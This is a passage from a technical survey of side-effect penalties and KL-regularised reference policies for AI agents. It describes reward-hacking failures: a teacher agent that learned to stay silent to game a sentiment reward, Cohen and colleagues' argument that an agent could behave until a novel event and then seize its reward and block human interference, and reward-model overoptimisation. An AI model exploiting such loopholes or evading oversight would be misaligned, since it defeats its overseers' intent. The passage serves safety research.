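Some levels contain devices that create new cells at random, so the outcome varies even if the agent does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley run the level without the agent, record 1,000 successive states and calculate how often each cell is occupied. They do the same after the agent has finished, then measure how far the cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other.

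Two sets of 1,000 states from the same random level differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly generated cells, so an agent that did nothing could appear to have side effects. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so halving it would take 4,000 states per set. Wainwright and Eckersley use this measurement only to test agents, because training on it would teach an agent to protect green cells in particular.

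*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes AUP agents trained in SafeLife without a simulator. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program recorded what it saw. A neural network learned to compress each view into one number, which became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, another network learned to estimate Q for that goal. The agent then trained on its real task, with a penalty for the difference between the second network's estimates for the chosen action and for doing nothing.

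The network predicts only how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goal after doing nothing, not what the world would look like. The table compares an agent that had no penalty with one that used AUP and one that used a simple penalty for differences from the starting state.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP | Starting-state penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% of unpenalised level | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
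| Remove red patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns near random cell-makers | 39% | 111% of unpenalised level | Usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty worked reasonably well while the surroundings were static. Once random cells appeared, the penalty counted changes the agent hadn't caused, and the agent wandered without completing its task.

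AUP needed about eight GPU-hours per run, compared with six without a penalty. Turner and colleagues gradually raised the penalty weight to 0.1 during training. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights made it stop moving. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, however wrong the network's estimates are, because the formula compares doing nothing with itself. A later section covers ways to adjust the weight during training.

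An error in the estimated value of doing nothing distorts the penalty unless the network makes the same error for every action, in which case it cancels out of the difference. Suppose the value of doing nothing is really 10, a harmless action also leaves the goal worth 10, and a harmful one reduces it to 8. With correct estimates, the harmless action gets no penalty and the harmful one gets a penalty of 2. If the network puts the value of doing nothing at 8, the harmless action gets a penalty of 2 and the harmful one gets none. With the same error, a penalty on losses alone would be zero for both actions, so it would miss the harm but wouldn't reverse the order.

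Some results suggest that such errors mattered. When the first network compressed each view into more numbers, the auxiliary goals were harder to learn and side effects tended to increase. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals also did poorly, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain this.

### Comparing future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues proposes rewarding an agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state of the world. To prevent interference, the agent gets full credit if it could do each task at least as quickly as an imaginary agent that had been idle since the start.

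If the real agent would need n steps to complete a task and the idle agent would need n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. With γ at 0.9 and n′ at 5, the credit is 0.59 whether the real agent needs three steps or five, but 0.43 if it needs eight. If the idle agent could never complete the task, the credit is zero. The agent gains nothing by saving the sushi, because an idle agent would have let the customer eat it. In a deterministic environment, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

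In the sushi test, an agent without a baseline took the dish in every episode, and one with an inaction baseline never did. When a neural network estimated how quickly the agent could do each task, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. The baseline made no difference to side effects in the other tests. In the largest test, with three boxes, the agent using the network averaged 1.04 side effects per episode with or without a baseline, compared with 3 for an agent without the future-task reward.

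These agents learned from their own experience what would happen if they did nothing. If an agent had tried doing nothing in a particular state, the program used what had happened next. If it hadn't, the program assumed that nothing would change. On small grids, where agents can try everything many times, this worked about as well as an exact model.

In a larger world, the same assumption could lead the agent to interfere again. If the agent had never waited while the sushi moved along the belt, the estimated baseline would leave the dish where it was, as the starting-state baseline does, and the agent would have a reason to save it.

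Random events cause a further problem, even with a perfect model. Suppose a person has a 10 per cent chance of entering a room and knocking over a vase. We don't want the agent to interfere with the person, or to break the vase itself when nobody comes in. If the baseline is an average over both possibilities, the vase is 90 per cent intact. When the person knocks it over, most of the loss counts against the agent, which gives it a reason to stop them.

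Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened on that same occasion if it had done nothing. A simulator can do this by replaying the same random numbers with the agent idle. They don't know how to do it in the real world, where nobody can observe whether the person would have come in.

### Predicting natural preferences

The same methods can apply to changes in people. A recommender system that maximises long-term engagement may learn to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues penalise a recommender for moving users away from their "natural" preferences.

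Ideally, natural preferences would be those of a user who knew about everything available and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can observe such a user, so Carroll and colleagues use the preferences people would develop if the system showed them random items. A random feed is only a rough substitute for having no recommender, because it can also change people's tastes.

To predict these preferences, they train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule converts those preferences into probabilities of choosing each item. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones. The researchers then simulate a user step by step under other recommenders, including the random one.

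The engagement score measures how well the chosen items match a user's preferences at the time. The deviation measure is that score minus the score the same items would get under the user's natural preferences. In training, Carroll and colleagues scored the items the user chose under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, and weighted the three scores equally. The objective therefore combines a starting-state baseline with a form of inaction baseline.

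They tested this on simulated users, so they could compare the estimates with the truth. The table shows two recommenders trained on the learned user model.

| Score | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Natural preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
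| Total | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to both baselines. The estimated totals ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalised recommender was more than twice its true total. Its true score on natural preferences was negative but the estimate was positive, so users appeared to be choosing items they would naturally have liked when they weren't. A company that rejected any system with an estimated total below 5 would have approved this one.

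One possible reason is that the unpenalised recommender took users into situations that were rare in the training records. If so, the estimates would be least reliable for the systems that change people most.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the network with an incorrect rule for how preferences lead to choices, and it still estimated preferences reasonably well. A worse rule led to worse predictions of users' choices, and a company could check those predictions against real records. But they designed the simulation so that a recommender could do better by shifting preferences, and real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

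### Who chooses the "no action" option

A gridworld agent has an action for doing nothing, but a language model that sends emails and makes payments could do nothing in several ways. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty reply as one of them. The agent could also refuse the request, ask for approval or save a draft. Each of these gives a different baseline, so the choice between them can change the penalty.

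In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes an insurance contract, set before the agent starts work, that names a default for every action with outside consequences. The default serves the same purpose as the action but commits the user to less. For example, the agent would save a draft instead of sending an email, prepare a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, or record the proposed change instead of deleting a database table.

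Each action then has a price, which Chen calls a toll:

toll = risk of taking the action − risk of taking the default

If the result is negative, the toll is zero. The paper's main risk measure gives extra weight to large losses. Suppose a payment has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and the draft carries no risk. The expected loss is $10, but with moderate risk aversion the measure gives $17.04, so the toll is $17.04. The contract prevents the company running the agent from naming the default after seeing the toll. Otherwise, the company might choose a slightly smaller payment with a risk of $16 as the default and reduce the toll to about $1.

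The contract doesn't make the estimate accurate. Chen suggests estimating the losses from a test environment, a model of cause and effect, or records of past behaviour. With any of these, the estimates have to cover what would happen after the default as well as after the action. If the estimated risk of the draft is $5 too high, the toll is $5 too low. Different actions have different defaults, so these errors won't generally cancel when an agent chooses between actions such as sending an email and making a payment.

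A cautious default can also be the wrong choice. If a company needs to warn its customers about a data breach, saving the email as a draft may do more harm than sending it. The toll is zero when the draft is riskier. But Chen expects exact tolls to be too slow to calculate for every action, so the system would use a cautious upper estimate. If that estimate exceeds the agent's remaining risk budget, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the default or asks a person.

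Chen proves that the total of the true tolls stays within the budget as long as every upper estimate is high enough. The proof doesn't show that tolls make an agent's behaviour safer overall, and an agent that can't do its job with less risk may refuse to do it. It is also hard to keep the estimates high enough when the agent responds to them, because standard calibration methods generally assume that its choices don't depend on the estimates.

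## Estimating a reference policy from a trusted one

A language model's reference policy looks easier to use than a but-for price or a simulated idle world, because anyone who has the model can compute its probabilities exactly, without a regression or a simulator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual penalty for each token as β(log p − log p_ref), where p is the token's probability under the model in training and p_ref is its probability under the reference.

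The reference policy is itself an estimate, often learned from examples of what trusted demonstrators did. If the estimate is wrong, the penalty measures distance from the wrong policy, even when that distance is computed exactly. The reference can be too permissive, giving probability to actions the demonstrators would never take, or too restrictive, ruling out actions they would accept. Both errors tend to be worst in situations unlike the examples.

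### What imitation training measures

An imitator learns by raising the probability it gives to the demonstrators' actual choices. The usual training loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, which has two parts:

training loss = entropy of the demonstrators + KL(trusted ‖ imitator)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are, and no imitator can reduce it. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is the divergence averaged over the trusted policy's probabilities.

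*A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) points out that the loss alone isn't enough to calculate an imitator's divergence from the demonstrators, because the demonstrators' entropy is unknown. A loss of 1.2 nats per decision means a divergence of 0.1 if the entropy is 1.1, and 0.5 if it is 0.7. Developers can still tell which of two imitators is closer to the demonstrators by comparing their losses on the same data, since the entropy cancels. But the comparison covers only the situations in the data, and an agent may reach others.

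We can also infer little about what a trained agent can do from a small divergence in this direction, as the proof by Cohen and colleagues showed. The agent in that proof only copied the imitator's error, but an agent can also enlarge the error. Suppose an imitator matches the demonstrators except that it gives a forbidden reply one time in a thousand. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is then only 0.001 nats, and for an agent that always gives the forbidden reply, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is only 6.9 nats.

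*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(imitator ‖ trusted), for an imitator that mixes the observed action frequencies with a small probability for every action. The proof assumes the trusted policy also gives every action some probability, so it doesn't cover actions that policy would never take. The bound is loosest in states that appear in few demonstrations.

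### Why a careful imitator permits too much

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator of the trusted policy would be too permissive in new situations, and that an agent could use this to get almost as much reward as if there were no penalty.

Their Bayesian imitator starts with every computer program that might describe the demonstrators' behaviour, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It raises the weight of programs that predict the demonstrations well, then predicts the next action with a weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, can't run on a real computer, but theorists use it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

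The main theorem concerns an event that has never happened before. For any amount of reward below the maximum, some policy exceeds that amount with a small total KL divergence. That divergence depends on the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target amount (strictly, the target multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far). It does not depend on how the demonstrators would behave.

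The proof starts by pairing each program that might describe the demonstrators with another that behaves identically until the event and then pursues reward. The second program is longer, because it has to recognise the event and search for a rewarding plan. If it needs Δ extra bits, its starting weight is 2^−Δ times that of the first.

The demonstrations can't reduce this ratio, because both programs predicted them equally well. So when the event occurs, programs that now pursue reward have at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's weight. An agent that follows the same reward-seeking plan departs from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its life. If Δ is 50, that is 35 nats, or 0.000035 nats per action when spread over a million later actions.

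Collecting more demonstrations barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but some always remain. For example, "the billionth step has arrived" takes very few bits to describe, and it is never true before that step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. An agent can copy the imitator until such an event, which uses none of its KL allowance, and then use the whole allowance.

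The theorem shows that there are policies that earn high reward and incur only a small penalty, but training might not find them. These policies are dangerous only if the reward is flawed enough that nearly maximising it does harm. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and stops people from interfering.

They also show that a different deviation measure could be worse. With a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, the agent could take a forbidden action 1 per cent of the time even if its reference were a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A finite KL limit with the same reference would rule the action out.

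### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They set up a written conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and the agent wrote a teacher's, with Mixtral as the agent's reference policy. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward based on a separate sentiment model's score of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

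A fixed penalty weight didn't work well. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a heavier penalty stopped it from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues instead built a limit into the agent, so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

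With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Because empty replies are short, the teacher could collect this reward many times. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, since Mixtral predicted more silence once the silence had begun. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force empty replies every time, but it used nearly all its budget moving towards them.

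A policy within 10 nats of the reference can confine itself to behaviour that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to a student. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral's own.

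They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, so the average divergence per token halved. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation, because changing course adds to the total divergence only once.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts:

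| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral v. 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The experiment shows that an agent can steer its reference into a simple pattern that earns high reward while incurring only a small penalty, but not how much of the damage came from errors in the reference. A budget of 20 nats lets an agent always do something that its reference would do once in 485 million conversations, so even a perfect copy of the demonstrators might have allowed some very odd teaching. Nobody could compare the reference with a perfect copy, because the demonstrators' true probabilities are unknown. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't confirm one step of the theory, that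 highly rewarded policies are simple because they are highly rewarded, since silence is simple whatever its reward.

### An imitator that underestimates

One proposed remedy is a reference policy that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure.

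This pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the difference.

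Suppose a customer-service imitator has three models of the human staff, and α is 0.05, low enough to keep all three.

| | Weight | Pass to a human | Grant refund | Delete account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

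The Bayesian average assigns a 2 per cent probability to deleting the customer's account, and an agent could increase that probability if deletion earned a high reward. The pessimistic imitator assigns deletion zero probability, because two plausible models do, and asks for help 30 per cent of the time.

If the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator keeps, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. KL(agent ‖ imitator) is therefore at least as large as KL(agent ‖ demonstrator), so a limit on the first also limits the second. An action the demonstrator would never take also has zero probability under the imitator, so any finite KL limit rules it out. The agent must be free to decline to act, because the imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, such as 0.7, and there may be no complete policy close to them.

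The true demonstrator stays among the kept models permanently with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, this probability is at least 99 per cent.

The drawback is a weak guarantee about how often the imitator asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time steps, has a finite expected value. Requests must therefore become rarer, but with the values above and three possible actions, the bound on that expected value is about 7 × 10¹⁹, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any real system will run.

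The imitator did much better in a toy example, choosing restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. There were about half a million possible models of the human agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 needed a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

Nobody knows how to build a good approximation for a large language model. The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be one of the candidate models, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. Developers could train several networks and take the minimum, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might make the same mistake.

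Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a practical method on similar lines. It combines existing models when they generate a response, rather than supplying a reference for training. The program picks one of several models at random, draws a response from it and calculates how probable the response is under every model. It accepts the response with this probability:

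average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities

The number s is how many of the models the designers believe are safe, though they needn't know which ones. With three models and s set to 2, the program accepts a response 94 per cent of the time if the models give it probabilities of 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008. It accepts a response only 3 per cent of the time if one model gives it a probability of 0.010 and the other two give it 0.0001. After R rejections, the program gives no answer. When s is 1, the numerator is the smallest of the models' probabilities, as in the pessimistic imitator.

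Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With R at 10 and safe models that fail once in a million responses, the limit is one in 100,000. The method doesn't need a definition of "unsafe", but it needs safe models that often assign similar probabilities to the same response. Even harmless language models may not do this, because there are so many ways to word an answer. The program would then often decline to respond. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

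Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use no reference policy in the penalty. Their agent earns rewards between 0 and 1, but its starting beliefs allow for a large loss of L. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new can gain the agent little and, as far as it knows, could lose it a great deal. If the total reward it predicts falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

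An open-minded Bayesian can't rule out that everything changes when a new event occurs. In the earlier theorem, this uncertainty gave the agent an excuse to pursue reward. In this proof, it makes the agent expect a loss and hand over control. If L is large enough, the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the L that the proof requires.

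This agent can't run on a real computer either, and it avoids good new events as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen note that it couldn't reach a level of performance above its mentors' if reaching that level were itself a simple new event. It might also build a successor without the same restraint.

### When the reference is too certain

The Bayesian imitator spreads its probability widely in new situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks trained to imitate robot demonstrations can instead concentrate their probability on a narrow range of actions.

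A robot's action is usually a set of continuous numbers, such as the force at each joint. The imitator predicts a normal distribution for each number, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. Training fits both to the states in the demonstrations, so the data don't constrain σ₀ in other states. Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ tended to shrink towards zero away from the demonstrations and kept shrinking as training went on, so the imitator's predictions were most confident where it had the least evidence.

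If the agent's own distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the imitator is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the agent's mean differs from the imitator's by 0.5, and σ is 0.1. The divergence is 1.6 nats if σ₀ is 0.5, but 51 nats if σ₀ is 0.05. The pull on the agent's action rises even faster. For an action a, it is proportional to

(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

so dividing σ₀ by ten multiplies the pull by a hundred. Since μ₀ is also unreliable away from the demonstrations, the penalty drags the agent hard towards actions that may be bad.

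Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of variance by giving agents a reference policy whose mean action achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance, and changing only its variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the training updates grew enormously, and the agents learned more slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

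To fix this, they replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, which predicts an action by comparing the current state with those in the demonstrations. It predicts actions similar to the demonstrated ones with a small variance when the state is near the demonstrations, but the variance rises to its large starting value far from them, which weakens the penalty.

They tested this on three simulated walking and running tasks, with 15 demonstrations each, and two simulated hand tasks, with 25 each. On the walking and running tasks, agents trained with the Gaussian-process reference did better than those trained with any other method tested. On one of the hand tasks, opening a door, the agents reached a 90 per cent success rate after 100,000 interactions, a quarter as many as a leading alternative needed.

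Another test on the door task shows that the variance was responsible. All the reference policies used the same mean action, which on its own succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained agent succeeded nearly every time. With variances from neural networks, including groups of networks that averaged their predictions, it never succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time and eventually got worse, so a penalty meant to preserve good behaviour made the agent much worse than its reference.

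A minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't stop the neural references from pulling the agent towards poor actions in states where the imitator had little training data. The variance has to rise in those states.

A Gaussian process takes longer to compute as the number of demonstrations grows. With 1,000 data points, a round of training on one running task took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it took 47. In that task, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as all 15, so developers may be able to use less data. Rudner and colleagues left learning from images for future work.

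Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, use an imitator that works with images. It is a neural network whose final layer makes its predictions return to a broad default in states unlike those in the demonstrations. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the ratio between the imitator's probability and the default probability. This reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in familiar states, and close to zero in unfamiliar states.

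The trained agent adjusted the actions of pi-0.5, a large model for controlling robots. It succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on five of six simulated tasks, and learned a task on a real robot with less than 30 minutes of practice. Scherer and colleagues changed several parts of the training method at once, so we can't tell from these results how much the broad default contributed.

Both repairs make the reference policy more permissive where it is uncertain. That is sensible when a simulated robot needs to explore and its mistakes are harmless. For an agent that could do lasting harm, it recreates the weakness that Cohen and colleagues identified. Their pessimistic imitator instead responds to uncertainty by lowering the probability of every action and asking for help. The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone is available to ask.

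Language models rarely produce an infinite penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that they usually give every token some probability, but whole sequences can still be extremely unlikely. If the agent always gives a response containing twenty tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy, those tokens add 138 nats to the penalty.

Whether that is too strict depends on the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without a KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the penalty improved results a lot, because without it the policy exploited errors in the reward. With a reward model trained to give cautious scores, results were better without the penalty, because the penalty excluded good policies.

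### Copying the reference where data are scarce

A designer can also require the agent to follow its reference policy wherever there is too little data to justify a change. This approach, called safe policy improvement, suits a hospital or company that has records of past decisions and wants a better policy without testing it on real people first. It aims for a new policy that is very probably no worse than the old one, within a small tolerance.

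One such method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If an action appears fewer than a chosen number of times, the new policy must give it the same probability as the old policy did. Among the other actions, the new policy can choose whichever looks best in the data. A softer version allows small departures everywhere but limits their total in each state, counting them more heavily where data are scarce.

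Both versions need the old policy's probabilities, and records of people's decisions don't include them. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimate them from the records in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019). If doctors prescribed a drug in 30 of the 100 cases that reached a certain state, the estimate is 30 per cent. If no case reached the state, every action gets the same probability.

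They prove that the guarantee still holds with an estimated policy, but that the tolerance grows by

(2R/(1 − γ)) · √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ))/(2N))

Here R is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the discount factor, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of separate histories in the records. The estimate adds 2δ to the chance that the guarantee fails. With 50 states, four actions and δ at 0.05, reducing the extra tolerance to a tenth of the highest possible total reward takes about 122,000 histories.

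No setting of the method removes this term. If one did, a designer could claim that an empty set of records came from a perfect policy and get a guarantee of perfect performance. Longer histories don't reduce the term either, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

In practice, using the estimate reduced performance much less than the bound allows. Simão and colleagues tested it on random problems with 50 states and four actions, using 10 to 2,000 histories. The new policies did slightly better on average with the estimated old policy than with the true one, but when there were few histories, their worst results were poorer. They suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes favour good actions, and that when the errors favour bad ones, the new policy can avoid the states where they occur.

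The downside was clearer in a simulated helicopter task, where a neural network estimated the old policy because the states are continuous and can't be counted exactly. The old policy scored 2.27 on average. The table gives the new policies' average scores and, in brackets, the share of new policies that scored above 2.27.

| Method | 3,000 steps of data, true old policy | 3,000 steps, estimated | 10,000 steps, true old policy | 10,000 steps, estimated |
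|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 2.85 (92.8%) | 2.29 (58.2%) | 3.34 (99.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
| Softer version | 2.99 (99.0%) | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.54 (100%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |

With 3,000 steps of data, the estimate of the old policy was so poor that SPIBB lost almost all of its improvement. It still did far better than an ordinary learning method with no reference, which scored −0.77 on the same data.

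A reference policy that performs badly by itself can still be useful. With 10,000 steps, a simpler estimate based on nearby states scored 1.26 when it controlled the helicopter, compared with 1.88 for the neural network. But the softer method scored 3.45 with the simpler estimate as its reference and 3.30 with the network.

SPIBB also limits the harm from a permissive reference in a way that a KL penalty doesn't. If the estimate wrongly gives a rarely seen action a probability of one in a thousand, the new policy must keep it at one in a thousand, however much reward the action seems to offer. Under a KL penalty, the agent could raise that probability almost to one with a KL divergence of less than 7 nats. SPIBB works best when the same states recur often enough to give useful counts. Few long prompts appear twice in a language model's training data, so a literal version of SPIBB would make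 the model copy its reference almost everywhere and learn very little.

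## Measuring distance from the reference policy and replacing it during training

A developer can calculate exactly how probable a single response is under the reference policy, but the KL divergence is an average over every response the model might give. There are too many to list, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses the model has just produced. A KL penalty therefore depends on two estimates, one of the trusted policy and one of the distance from it.

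### Three estimates of the same distance

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compares three common estimators of KL divergence: the log ratio (−ln r), half its square, and r − 1 − ln r. Here r is the reference policy's probability of a sampled response divided by the trained model's probability of it.

In the earlier refund example, the trained model grants half of all requests and the reference grants 10 per cent. So r is 0.2 when the model grants a request and 1.8 when it passes one on, and the true divergence is 0.511 nats.

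| Estimator | Request granted | Request passed on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln r | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 |
| ½(ln r)² | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 |
| r − 1 − ln r | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 |

The log ratio and r − 1 − ln r are unbiased, meaning that their averages equal the true divergence. The half-square is biased, but only slightly when the two policies are close. The log ratio is noisy, and here it is negative half the time, although a true divergence is never negative. Adding r − 1, which averages zero, reduces the noise, so many programmers prefer r − 1 − ln r.

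### From an estimate to a training signal

An unbiased estimate can still train the model incorrectly. A change in the model's probabilities affects the divergence by changing both r for each response and how often each response occurs. If a developer puts the estimate in the loss, the quantity training minimises, the software normally accounts only for the change in r. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, training accounts only for the change in how often each response occurs.

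In the refund example, the true divergence rises at a rate of 2.197 per unit increase in the probability of granting the refund. The table shows the average rate that training would use.

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| −ln r | 0 | 2.197 |
| ½(ln r)² | 2.197 | 1.122 |
| r − 1 − ln r | 1.6 | 0.597 |

Adding the log ratio to the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. Half the squared log ratio gives the correct gradient, even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Tang and Munos show that r − 1 − ln r gives the gradient for forward KL. A developer who used it to get the reverse-KL policy from the earlier example, which grants 45 per cent of requests, would therefore get the forward-KL policy, which grants 59 per cent.

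Using r − 1 − ln r as a penalty in the reward can push the model away from the reference policy. Here r is the reference's probability of an action divided by the model's. Suppose the reference grants 10 per cent of requests and the model grants only 1 per cent. The penalty is then 6.7 for granting a request and 0.004 for passing one on, so the model learns to grant even fewer.

Programs usually apply the loss to each token separately, which adds another complication for longer responses. Suppose a model and its reference both choose between two topics with equal probability, then write identically about the first but differ by 2 nats on the second. The model could reduce its total divergence by choosing the second topic less often. A token-by-token loss doesn't train it to do so, because the two policies already choose each topic with the same probability.

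Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested two of the estimators by training language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With r − 1 − ln r in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every penalty weight they tried. Putting the log ratio in the loss often made training unstable.

The two stable versions were the log ratio in the reward and r − 1 − ln r in the loss. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, uses the second. The log ratio in the reward gave better results. At a weight of 0.05, its average advantage for the 7-billion-parameter model was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions unlike the training problems. For the other model, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science.

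Shah and colleagues left out the half-square because its value is biased. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares all three estimators in the loss for diffusion language models and reports that only the half-square gave stable training. These models refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it token by token.

### Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

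Even a correctly calculated penalty may not stop reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early test of this, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement and trained language models against other reward models that imitated it. As the language models moved away from their starting point, their scores from the imitation reward models kept rising, but their gold-standard scores peaked and then fell. At a given distance, a KL penalty raised the imitation score but didn't measurably improve the gold-standard score, so by that measure stopping training earlier would have worked as well.

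*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the protection a divergence penalty gives depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Suppose the reference policy has a one in a trillion chance of producing a worthless response that the reward model scores at a million. A policy that produces such a response one time in a thousand gains 1,000 in average reward, but diverges from the reference by only about 0.02 nats. If even larger errors are common enough, a policy can get arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the reference.

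If the errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are too rare for this. A response scored 30 standard deviations too high is so improbable under the reference policy that giving such responses 1 per cent of the time adds about 4.5 nats of divergence, while raising the average reward by only 0.3 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined appeared to have errors of this milder kind, but they warn that future models might not.

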